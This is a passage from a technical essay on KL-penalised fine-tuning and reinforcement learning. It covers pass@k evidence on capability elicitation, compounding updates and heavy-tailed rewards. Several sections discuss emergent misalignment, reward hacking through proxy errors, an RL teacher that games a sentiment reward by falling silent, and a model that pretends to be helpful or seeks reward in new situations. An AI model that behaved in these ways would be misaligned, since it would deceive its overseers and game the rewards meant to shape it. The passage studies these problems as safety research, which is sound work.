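Besides making a model forget abilities, fine-tuning can add unwanted behaviour on unrelated prompts. In emergent misalignment, training on a small, specialised dataset makes a model behave harmfully far outside that dataset's subject. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn that the problem can be hard to detect from the training data alone. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that such a model can be realigned quickly in several ways, but a developer first has to notice that something is wrong. A KL averaged over only the training prompts could miss the change.

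The evidence that a small shift protects safety comes from harmless training tasks. Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting included tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The average drop in scores was small when the model had shifted little. These results may not carry over to emergent misalignment, which starts from training data that itself favours bad behaviour.

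Kaczér and colleagues tested five defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- a KL penalty towards a safe reference model
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal features
- steering the model's internal activity with an "evil" persona vector during training
- mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset
- inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the unwanted behaviour

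A good defence had to prevent broad misalignment while letting the model learn the customer's task, even if that task was narrowly harmful. The best defence overall was mixing in general examples that the team selected by the difference in perplexity between an aligned and a misaligned model. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, and the difference in log perplexity between two models is the average log ratio of their token probabilities. The team therefore chose examples using a measure of how far misalignment shifts the model on text outside the narrow task.

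The choice of prompts matters for a KL penalty too. Jung and colleagues' bound on the increase in unwanted responses covers only the prompts on which the KL is measured, so a small KL on the customer's training prompts does not limit the increase on ordinary questions. Penalizing KL on the training prompts also makes the task harder to learn.

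## Can fine-tuning produce what the base model could not?

Read literally, the question almost always has the answer no, because the softmax function that produces a model's token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has some probability under the base model. This has little to do with ability, since it is also true of a network with random weights. If such a network gave 150,000 tokens equal probability, it would write any particular proof of 1,000 tokens about once in 10⁵¹⁷⁶ attempts.

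A useful test has to be based on what the base model can produce with realistic effort. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and divergence from the reference. Training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable is capability elicitation, and training that changes the set is capability creation. They offer the idea as a diagnostic and give no single way to measure it.

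Whether fine-tuning has created a capability or only elicited one depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the fine-tuned model solves it half the time. If 100 attempts are allowed, the base model has a 1% chance of success, so training has created a capability. The base model is almost certain to succeed if allowed 100,000 attempts, in which case training has only elicited the capability, so a claim of either kind needs to state the number of attempts.

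### Four regimes

Li and Liu sort the possible gains from fine-tuning into four regimes. The password and the one-in-a-thousand solution below are illustrations added here.

| Regime | How the base model reaches the behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Ordinary sampling | Keeping to a requested format |
| Tail reweighting | Repeated sampling | A solution that comes up once in a thousand attempts |
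| Barrier-crossing discovery | Several unlikely steps in a row | Solving a task through a long series of tool calls |
| Unsupported | Not at all | Stating a random 20-digit password chosen after pretraining |

SFT and reinforcement learning have similar effects on common behaviours. For rare behaviours, training with a reward or an answer checker works better, and benchmark scores can jump even though the base model already had the behaviour. Behaviours behind a barrier need something that preserves partial progress, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that return new information. Unsupported behaviours need new data or a different model.

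Li and Liu define the unsupported regime by a base probability of exactly zero, but the password belongs there too, because its base probability is about 10⁻²⁰ and in practice sampling will not produce it.

### Ten steps of one in ten

Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The whole solution has probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If training rewards only the final answer, a run with 16,000 attempts has about a two in a million chance of producing any reward.

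A checker that recognises each correct step makes success much more likely. If a search samples 44 candidates for a step, at least one is correct 99% of the time. A search that keeps a correct candidate at each step before moving on completes all ten steps 91% of the time, using at most 440 single-step samples.

Rewards for intermediate steps have a similar effect in training. With 16 attempts, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets the first step right, so training has a correct step to reinforce from the start. If training raises each step's probability to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time without search.

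Rewards for final answers can also be enough if the training set includes easier problems. Suppose some problems need only two of the ten steps. The base model solves these 1% of the time, often enough for reinforcement learning to start. If this training raises the probability of every step to 0.5, and the skill carries over to the ten-step problem, the model solves that problem about once in a thousand attempts. That is about ten million times as often as before, although no ten-step solution has been rewarded.

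This is the best theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can create capabilities. The samples come from the current policy, so they are limited to what that policy can find, but this limit shifts as training changes the policy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that a training curriculum can take a model beyond what its base could do. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they credit the search, interaction or new information that accompanies it. The easy-to-hard example has none of these. It uses ordinary sampling and a final reward, and the new capability comes only from the order of the problems.

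### The pass@k test

Researchers usually measure accessible support with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and when k is large it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all within k samples.

Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute

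pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs exclude the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 55%, because it now rarely solves the second problem even in 100 attempts.

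With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential tilt raises the odds of a correct answer on training problems and doesn't change them on other problems, so pass@k can't fall at any k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than its base model, training has done something that the tilt doesn't predict.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in many pairs of models. In mathematics, they compared the base models Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO on school and competition problems. They also tested two stronger RLVR models, including the DAPO model that the Qwen team later analysed token by token. Their largest k was 128 for most problem sets and 1,024 for the hardest.

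The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the two stronger RLVR models began nearly 30 points above their base models and still lost the lead. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with images, where the trained models were usually compared with an instruction-tuned starting model.

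They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it at several points in training.

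| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Throughout, ordinary accuracy rose while pass@256 fell. A possible reason for the fall is that GRPO sampled only eight answers on each visit to a problem, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time earns no reward on 92% of visits. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and can lower that success rate further.

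Reduced randomness explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although a pull towards the base model should have raised pass@128.

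They explain the result by contrasting language models with game-playing programs, which can learn Go from scratch and keep improving. The space of possible texts is so much larger that reinforcement learning could hardly start without a pretrained model to produce sensible attempts. The pretrained model also limits the search, because attempts far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

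Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems the model could solve in this comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from long solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above that of its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Some of the gain may come from response length. Wang and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 3,072 tokens per response because of its short context window, and long reasoning solutions can run well past that.

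### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

Given enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the correct answer 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of 30, and the curves still behaved similarly. They also read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six, but that is too few problems to support much by itself. Programming problems offer a better safeguard, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely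 to be a fluke.

The objection to the choice of k is harder to answer. The score at a given k mostly reflects how many problems have a success rate above about 1/k, and because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, every model reaches 100% at a large enough k. Yue and colleagues argue that their sampling budgets are practical, but at k = 1,024 and up to 16,384 tokens per response, one problem can take almost 17 million tokens. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 1,024 answers to use.

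Each curve is also least certain at its right-hand end. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, so the last point depends on whether a single set of samples happened to include a success. On a 30-problem exam, one lucky sample can raise the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Some of their own results weaken the claim that the base model always wins at large k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same 2,000 problems. At k = 256, the model trained with Reinforce++ was about half a point ahead of the base model on the training problems, the test problems and MATH-500, a general set of 500 competition problems. All six trained models were ahead of the base model on MATH-500. These results show that reinforcement learning can triple accuracy with almost no loss of coverage, but the leads are too small to be evidence of new ability.

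The longest run also isn't a good test of extended training. At 128 problems per step, its 450 steps went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on the test problems, so the model was largely learning the specific training problems. A run with fresh problems of increasing difficulty might have a different result, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model.

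Even the gain that everyone accepts, more reliable success on problems the base model could already solve, is far from complete. For all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

### Does a good opening replace the training?

Yue and colleagues gave their base models the plain prompt used in training, with no worked examples. Base models often start their responses badly with such a prompt, and experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much this matters. They looked for a short opening that makes a base model reason well, and started every response with it. They took the 20 most probable openings, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most often. They did not use the correct answers in this search.

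The chosen opening was "Alright," for Qwen3-14B. For Olmo-3-7B, it was a full stop to end the prompt's last sentence, then a blank line and "Okay". These two-token openings raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87% for Qwen and from 42% to 78% for Olmo. The versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 87% for Qwen and 75% for Olmo.

Harder exams separate the two models. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

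| Model and exam | Base | Base with opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10%; 38% | 30%; 62% | 27%; 58% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 8%; 25% | 21%; 43% | 22%; 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 2023 | 46%; 84% | 72%; 92% | 71%; 94% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12%; 52% | 23%; 57% | 35%; 69% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 12%; 42% | 23%; 44% | 30%; 57% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 31%; 87% | 60%; 92% | 66%; 94% |

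For Qwen3-14B, the opening matches reinforcement learning almost everywhere. When Wang and colleagues fixed the opening and then trained for 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 hardly rose further. The first row also shows a flaw in simple pass@k comparisons. Training appears to raise pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 20 points if the base model is measured without the opening, but the base model is slightly ahead when measured with it.

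Another experiment with Olmo tested which part of a response accounts for the gain from reinforcement learning. One model wrote the start of each response, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other finished it. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 78% when the trained model started and the base model finished. With the roles reversed, it was 44%, close to the 42% that the base model scores alone. On these problems, reinforcement learning improved accuracy almost entirely by changing how Olmo began its responses.

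This result is the strongest evidence for elicitation. Two tokens that are the same for every problem can't supply the mathematics, so if they reproduce the gain from training, the base model must already be able to solve the problems. The Qwen team's token comparison also supports elicitation, since the tokens that RLVR promoted were usually among the base model's top three.

The case is weaker on harder material. On both AIME exams, the trained Olmo model beat the base model with its opening by 7 to 12 points at k = 1 and by 12 to 13 points at k = 16. Each pass@16 figure is uncertain by about 8 points, but the trained model also led by 5 points at both values of k on a third test, with 300 olympiad problems. Training may have added something here that this opening can't supply, though a better opening might exist.

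Openings did not help every model or task. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and starting with "Alright," lowered Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test from 86% to 83%. Their reinforcement learning runs were short and used 7,500 competition problems, many of which the model could solve once it had a good opening, so the runs had little chance to teach it anything new.

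Wang and colleagues also traced where these openings came from. The released base version of Olmo had already trained on synthetic reasoning solutions, 83% of which begin with "Okay". The researchers repeated a tenth of that training with every "Okay" changed to "Chicken". When responses started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited text scored 2%. So the base model learned some of its reasoning from worked solutions, during a stage that counts as pretraining when "base" and "fine-tuned" models are compared.

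### Reaching further into the tail

The way standard RLVR assigns credit may keep the model close to responses that the base model already gave high probability. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, a method that assigns credit differently. It computes the probability of every token in a response twice, once normally and once with a known correct solution in the prompt. If the response is correct, tokens that were more likely without the solution get extra credit. Wrong responses get the ordinary GRPO update.

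These tokens are meant to mark places where the model diverged from what it would write if shown the solution, and still succeeded. They include words such as "wait", "another" and "consider", while words such as "conclude" and "final" tend to show the opposite pattern. Oddly, the paper's derivation implies that if the prompt with the solution acts as an ideal guide to success, the tokens with extra credit are those after which the model is less likely than average to succeed. Suppose the current policy succeeds 40% of the time from some point, but only 20% of the time after a particular token. The ideal guide halves that token's probability, and RLRT doubles its credit, up to a limit, whenever it does lead to a correct answer.

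To see how far this moved the model, Kim and colleagues took 30 problems that the starting model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. They looked at positions where the trained and starting models differed strongly, using the same threshold as the Qwen team. Tokens with a starting probability below one in a thousand became the new first choice more than ten times as often with RLRT as with GRPO. RLSD, which gives the extra credit to the opposite tokens, behaved like GRPO. At these positions, about half of the RLRT model's 20 most likely tokens were also in the starting model's top 20, compared with about 80% for the other two methods.

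Accuracy rose as well. On AIME 2024, pass@16 for Qwen3-8B-Base was 33% before training, 40% after GRPO and 63% after RLRT. On AIME 2026, an exam held after the model's release, the corresponding figures were 30%, 37% and 53%. On HMMT, another 2026 competition, both methods raised pass@16 from 30% to 33%. On both AIME exams, RLRT had a higher pass@k than GRPO and two methods designed to encourage exploration, at every k up to 256.

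Kim and colleagues conclude that RLRT produces new behaviour beyond the base model's knowledge. Their evidence does show that reinforcement learning need not produce the narrow shifts seen in standard RLVR. Changing how credit is assigned can alter the model's candidate tokens and greatly increase coverage at k = 16.

The argument that RLRT adds new capability has two gaps. The comparison up to k = 256 covers the other training methods but not the base model, so it doesn't test the range where Yue and colleagues found base models overtaking their trained versions. The base model also wasn't given a helpful opening. The opening "Alright," alone raised the pass@16 of the larger Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024 by 24 points, compared with RLRT's gain of 30 on the same exam.

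Producing tokens that were rare before fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability either. Olmo-3-7B gives "Okay" a probability of about one in 77,000 directly after the prompt. But when Wang and colleagues put that word there, the model scored 75% on MATH-500 without further training. A method that raised the probability of "Okay" in that position would appear to reach far into the tail of the model's distribution, but it would only elicit an ability the model already had.

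Such a release can be large, as with another of Kim and colleagues' starting models, Qwen3-8B. It had already learned to reason at length, but they ran it with this mode switched off. GRPO raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25% to 70% and its pass@16 from 63% to 87%. Much of the gain could be the return of the reasoning they had switched off, so these figures alone don't show that GRPO created a new ability.

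### Which models have researchers tested?

The comparison requires many samples from the model before and after training, so outsiders can run it only when the developer has released both versions. All the models in these three studies are open, and none has more than 32 billion parameters. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps and Wang and colleagues for 300, mostly on math problems with a single final answer to check.

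Results from such runs are weak evidence about much longer training that includes tools, feedback from an environment and a steady supply of harder problems. Li and Liu expect barriers to fall under those conditions, and Yue and colleagues also name longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as the most promising ways past the limit they found. Developers of closed frontier models have both the base and trained models, so they could settle much of the question by publishing pass@k curves for each, using the best opening they can find for the base model, and checking by hand the problems that only the trained model solves.

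## What fails in the free-energy picture when the update is large?

If rewards are bounded, the exponential tilt π* is the best policy at every positive β, even when β is small and π* is far from the reference. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives this result and the shortfall identity for tasks with several stages, where the environment responds between the policy's actions.

As β falls, however, the reference determines less of the result. Suppose two reference models answer the earlier mathematics question. One shows full working 1% of the time, and the other does so once in a million attempts. Both give the correct answer without working 9% of the time and are otherwise wrong. The table gives the share of answers that show full working at the optimum.

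| β | Reference at 1% | Reference at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.0006% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.05, the two optima are almost identical, but the distance travelled differs (4.6 nats against 13.8). As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward, and the reference only affects how it is split among ties. The trained model is still exactly a reweighted reference, but by then the reward determines nearly everything about it.

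### Small steps that compound

A developer can also build a large update out of small ones. Suppose the developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference, and repeats the process. The table shows four such rounds, starting from the reference that shows full working 1% of the time.

| Round | KL from the previous round | KL from the original | Full working |
|---|---|---|---|
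| 1 | 0.12 nats | 0.12 nats | 6% |
| 2 | 0.28 nats | 0.92 nats | 26% |
| 3 | 0.30 nats | 2.49 nats | 60% |
| 4 | 0.15 nats | 3.67 nats | 84% |

The KLs of the four rounds add up to 0.86 nats, but the final model is 3.67 nats from the original. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) and rescales them, so four rounds multiply them by exp(4r), which is the tilt for β = 0.25. The sum is too small because each round's KL averages its log ratio over that round's responses, while the KL from the original averages the sum of the same log ratios over the final model's responses, which are concentrated where every round raised the probability.

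With Gaussian rewards, the KL from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. If β equals the standard deviation of the rewards, each round moves the model 0.5 nats from its current reference, but ten rounds move it 50 nats from the original, not the 5 nats obtained by adding the rounds. A training log that records only the KL from the current reference would show 0.5 nats every round.

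Errors in the reward compound too. In the earlier example of a faulty reward, bad responses had a total probability of 0.1% and the reward overrated them by 1. One round at β = 1 raises their share to only 0.27%. After seven rounds they make up most of the model's responses, although no single round moves the model more than 0.13 nats from the previous one.

Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can hold training back. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens. A policy needs a weak penalty to get close to the highest reward, but under a weak penalty, ordinary gradient training can make the best responses rarer before it makes them common. This happens because the extra factor of π(a) makes common answers pull ahead of rare ones. In the three-response example without a penalty, the first update raises the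 bare answer's score about four times as much as full working's, although full working earns twice the reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that training can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises steadily. In their example, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training makes it so rare that the policy then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the base model. The tilt itself never lowers the probability of the best response, so the drop comes from the path that training takes.

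Their remedy is a strong penalty with regular resets. The penalty keeps each round's optimum close and easy to reach, and the resets let the rounds add up to a large change. They prove that this works for policies that train only a final layer on fixed pretrained features. They cite ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's training as examples of resets in practice. They also show that the methods behind the Kimi language models have a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

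Experiments on full language models support the same conclusion. *ARMOR* compared a fixed reference with resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps, and all three reset schedules reached a higher peak than the fixed reference. The quality of the starting reference also mattered. Training could recover from a checkpoint whose performance had already dropped, but final performance was markedly higher when training started from the best checkpoint.

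*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. The formula can't explain such a benefit, because it gives the same optimum for four completed rounds at β = 1 as for one run at β = 0.25. Any difference between them must come from how training proceeds.

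With resets, the penalty controls the size of each step and no longer limits the total distance.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The tilt requires a finite Z, and unbounded rewards can make Z infinite. Suppose a response from the reference has a reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one response in a trillion has a reward above a million. A policy that gives those responses 0.1% of its probability, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, is 0.02 nats from the reference, but its average reward is at least 1,000 higher.

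A higher threshold gives an even larger gain in average reward per nat of KL divergence. Moving one millionth of the probability to rewards above a trillion adds at least a million to the average reward and 0.00004 nats to the divergence. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because exp(t/β) eventually grows faster than 1/t² shrinks. Z is therefore infinite at every β, and for any policy there is another with a higher penalised reward.

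Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for every heavy-tailed reward, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They split the proxy reward into true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and true quality doesn't, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL close to zero, with true quality no better than the base model's.

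When the reward has light tails, a limit on KL also limits the gain in reward, but an optimum may exist only if β is large enough. For example, if the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), the tail counts as light, but Z is infinite for any β of 1 or less.

A light-tailed error doesn't harm the optimum if it is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality, if it has no upper bound, then rises without limit as β falls. The tilt's factor exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β), so the tilt reweights quality exactly as it would without any error. This argument needs Z to be finite at each β, but with a tail like e^(−t), Z is infinite when β is small.

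Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They construct a case where quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the proxy makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1. The errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Selecting for very high proxy scores then mostly finds mediocre responses with large positive errors, because these are more common than responses good enough to score that high on quality alone. Average quality approaches 1 without exceeding it, although Kwa and colleagues say it falls back to 0. It approaches 1 because a slightly better response needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.

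### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens did.

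A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to test the extreme tails, because it is unlikely to include anything rarer than about one in 16,000, and the dangerous responses in the example above are one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. Llama gives the best one they found a probability of about e^(−1340), so producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With a heavy-tailed reward, by contrast, a small divergence can raise the average reward a lot.

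The evidence suggests these two reward models have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light tails also don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on true quality, though they add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

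A real model's responses have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and one has the highest reward. Strictly speaking, then, the reward can't have a heavy tail, and a tilt always exists. But the tilt can be just as bad as in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the reward in the example is capped at a million, with any higher reward lowered to the cap. Responses at the cap together have a reference probability of one in a trillion, yet the optimum puts most of its probability on them at any β below about 36,000.

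Bounding the reward more tightly avoids the problem, and the pass-or-fail checks in RLVR bound it automatically. But the bound can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits have heavy tails. If the developer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### References that are nearly certain

The penalty can also fail because of the reference. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities. The reference was a neural network that had learned from expert demonstrations to predict a bell curve over actions, with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

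KL(π‖π0) = log(σ0/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ0)²] / (2σ0²) − ½

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.1. The KL is 0.5 nats when the reference's standard deviation, σ0, is also 0.1, 97 nats when σ0 is 0.01, and nearly 10,000 nats when σ0 is 0.001. The gradient of the penalty also grows as 1/σ0², so a nearly certain reference overwhelms the reward and makes training unstable.

Rudner and colleagues found that these references were most certain where they had the least information. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the network's predicted spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The penalty therefore pulled the robot hardest towards the reference's actions in situations missing from the expert's demonstrations. Setting a minimum spread prevents the explosion but doesn't show where the reference is unreliable. The team replaced the network with a Gaussian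 process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data, and the robots then learned much better.

The problem is milder for language models because tokens are separate choices with no numerical distance between them. A policy that always picks a token with reference probability p has a KL divergence of −log p from the reference, which grows with the logarithm of the token's rarity rather than the square of a distance. The KL penalty can still prevent useful learning. If the reference gives a wrong token a probability near 1 and the right one a probability of one in a million, the right token needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to overtake it. SFT for many passes over a few examples could produce such a reference.

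### What does a KL limit guarantee about conduct?

Some alignment researchers hope that the penalty keeps the model predicting text, as it did in pretraining, as well as keeping it fluent. They regard a predictor as safer than a system that pursues goals of its own. *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a series by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues on conditioning predictive models, discusses the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a model that still predicts text, but as if it had learned some extra fact about where the text came from.

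The main support for the hypothesis is Korbak and colleagues' result that the KL-penalised optimum is a Bayesian update of the reference. For example, if a reward is 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising it while staying as close as possible to the reference amounts to conditioning on there being a cat. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update, or rewards equal to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that the response has the desired property. They think stopping a run early may work about as well as an explicit penalty, because Gao and colleagues got similar gold rewards with both.

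The post also lists reasons for doubt. A reward for helpfulness could select either "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would score well in training. Mode collapse is a sign that trained models depart from the Bayesian optimum, and they may depart from it in other ways too. A commenter on the post suggested that the penalties used in practice are so weak that training is like seeing each example 50 times.

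The formula can describe almost any fine-tuned model as an update of its reference, so the formula alone can't confirm the hypothesis. The hypothesis has content only as a prediction about how the model behaves on new prompts, which is how Hubinger and colleagues intend it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether staying close to a predictor provides much protection. Developers trust human behavior, but the penalty measures distance from a model that only approximates it. Pretraining makes KL(people‖model) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖model) small, but together these don't limit KL(policy‖people). Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a 1% probability because of its uncertainty. Then KL(people‖model) is just 0.01 nats, and a policy can take the action half the time with a KL(policy‖model) of 1.6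 nats.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is largest in new situations. They analyse an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every possible program for generating human behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One such program imitates people until some unprecedented event occurs, then pursues the highest reward. If it is 20 bits longer than plain imitation, it gets about a millionth of plain imitation's weight. Past data can't reduce this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. A policy that follows the reward-seeking program therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but so slowly that the safe KL limit hardly rises.

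No real language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the Mixtral-8x7B base model played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats from the base model for each 256-token conversation.

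With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and so for more reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so each further empty turn added almost no KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

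Ten nats correspond to an event that happens about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even this share of real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's worries with silence. They take this as evidence that the base model makes simple, inhuman behaviour more likely than it is among people. The experiment doesn't confirm the full theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. The result therefore doesn't show whether reward-maximising behaviour in general is simple enough to require only a small divergence from the base model.

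Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the average KL per token, but the agent fell silent at least as often. A low average is little reassurance for agents on long tasks, because a single early shift can determine everything that follows.

Both arguments could be right about this experiment. The silent teacher may be very close to Mixtral conditioned on high student sentiment, and it is still a bad teacher. The dispute is about what is in the low-probability tail of a pretrained model. If the tail contains only things that people rarely do, a large update makes the model resemble unusual people. But if it also contains behaviour that pretraining failed to rule out, a large update can select behaviour that no person has ever shown.

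The earlier bound for a single event gives little protection against rare disasters. A disaster's probability can rise from one in a trillion under the reference to one in a thousand at a KL of 0.02 nats, and to more than one in three at 10 nats. A finite KL guarantees that an event is impossible only if it was already impossible under the reference.

Cohen and colleagues still consider KL better than total variation distance, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event. They prove that the best policy under a limit on total variation raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward. They propose changing the reference to a "pessimistic" predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the plausible models include a correct model of the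 trusted people, any policy within a KL limit of this predictor is also within the same limit of the people. No one yet knows how to build such a predictor at the scale of a language model.

### Equilibrium and phase transitions

A training run stops after a limited number of steps, and its result can depend on the random seed, the learning rate and the order of the problems, as well as on β. In this respect training differs from the cooling material that the physical vocabulary suggests. A material that stays in contact with its surroundings for long enough reaches equilibrium, and its state then depends only on the temperature, not on its history.

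A sudden change in behaviour during training also may not be a phase transition, and Li and Liu don't assume that every jump in performance is one. In physics, a sharp transition is a break in the free energy or its derivatives, which appears only in the limit of infinitely many particles. With finitely many responses and bounded rewards, log Z is a smooth function of β, so it has no such break. Even where the ranking reverses in the three-response example, the probability of full working rises smoothly, from 26% at β = 0.5 to 43% at β = 0.4.

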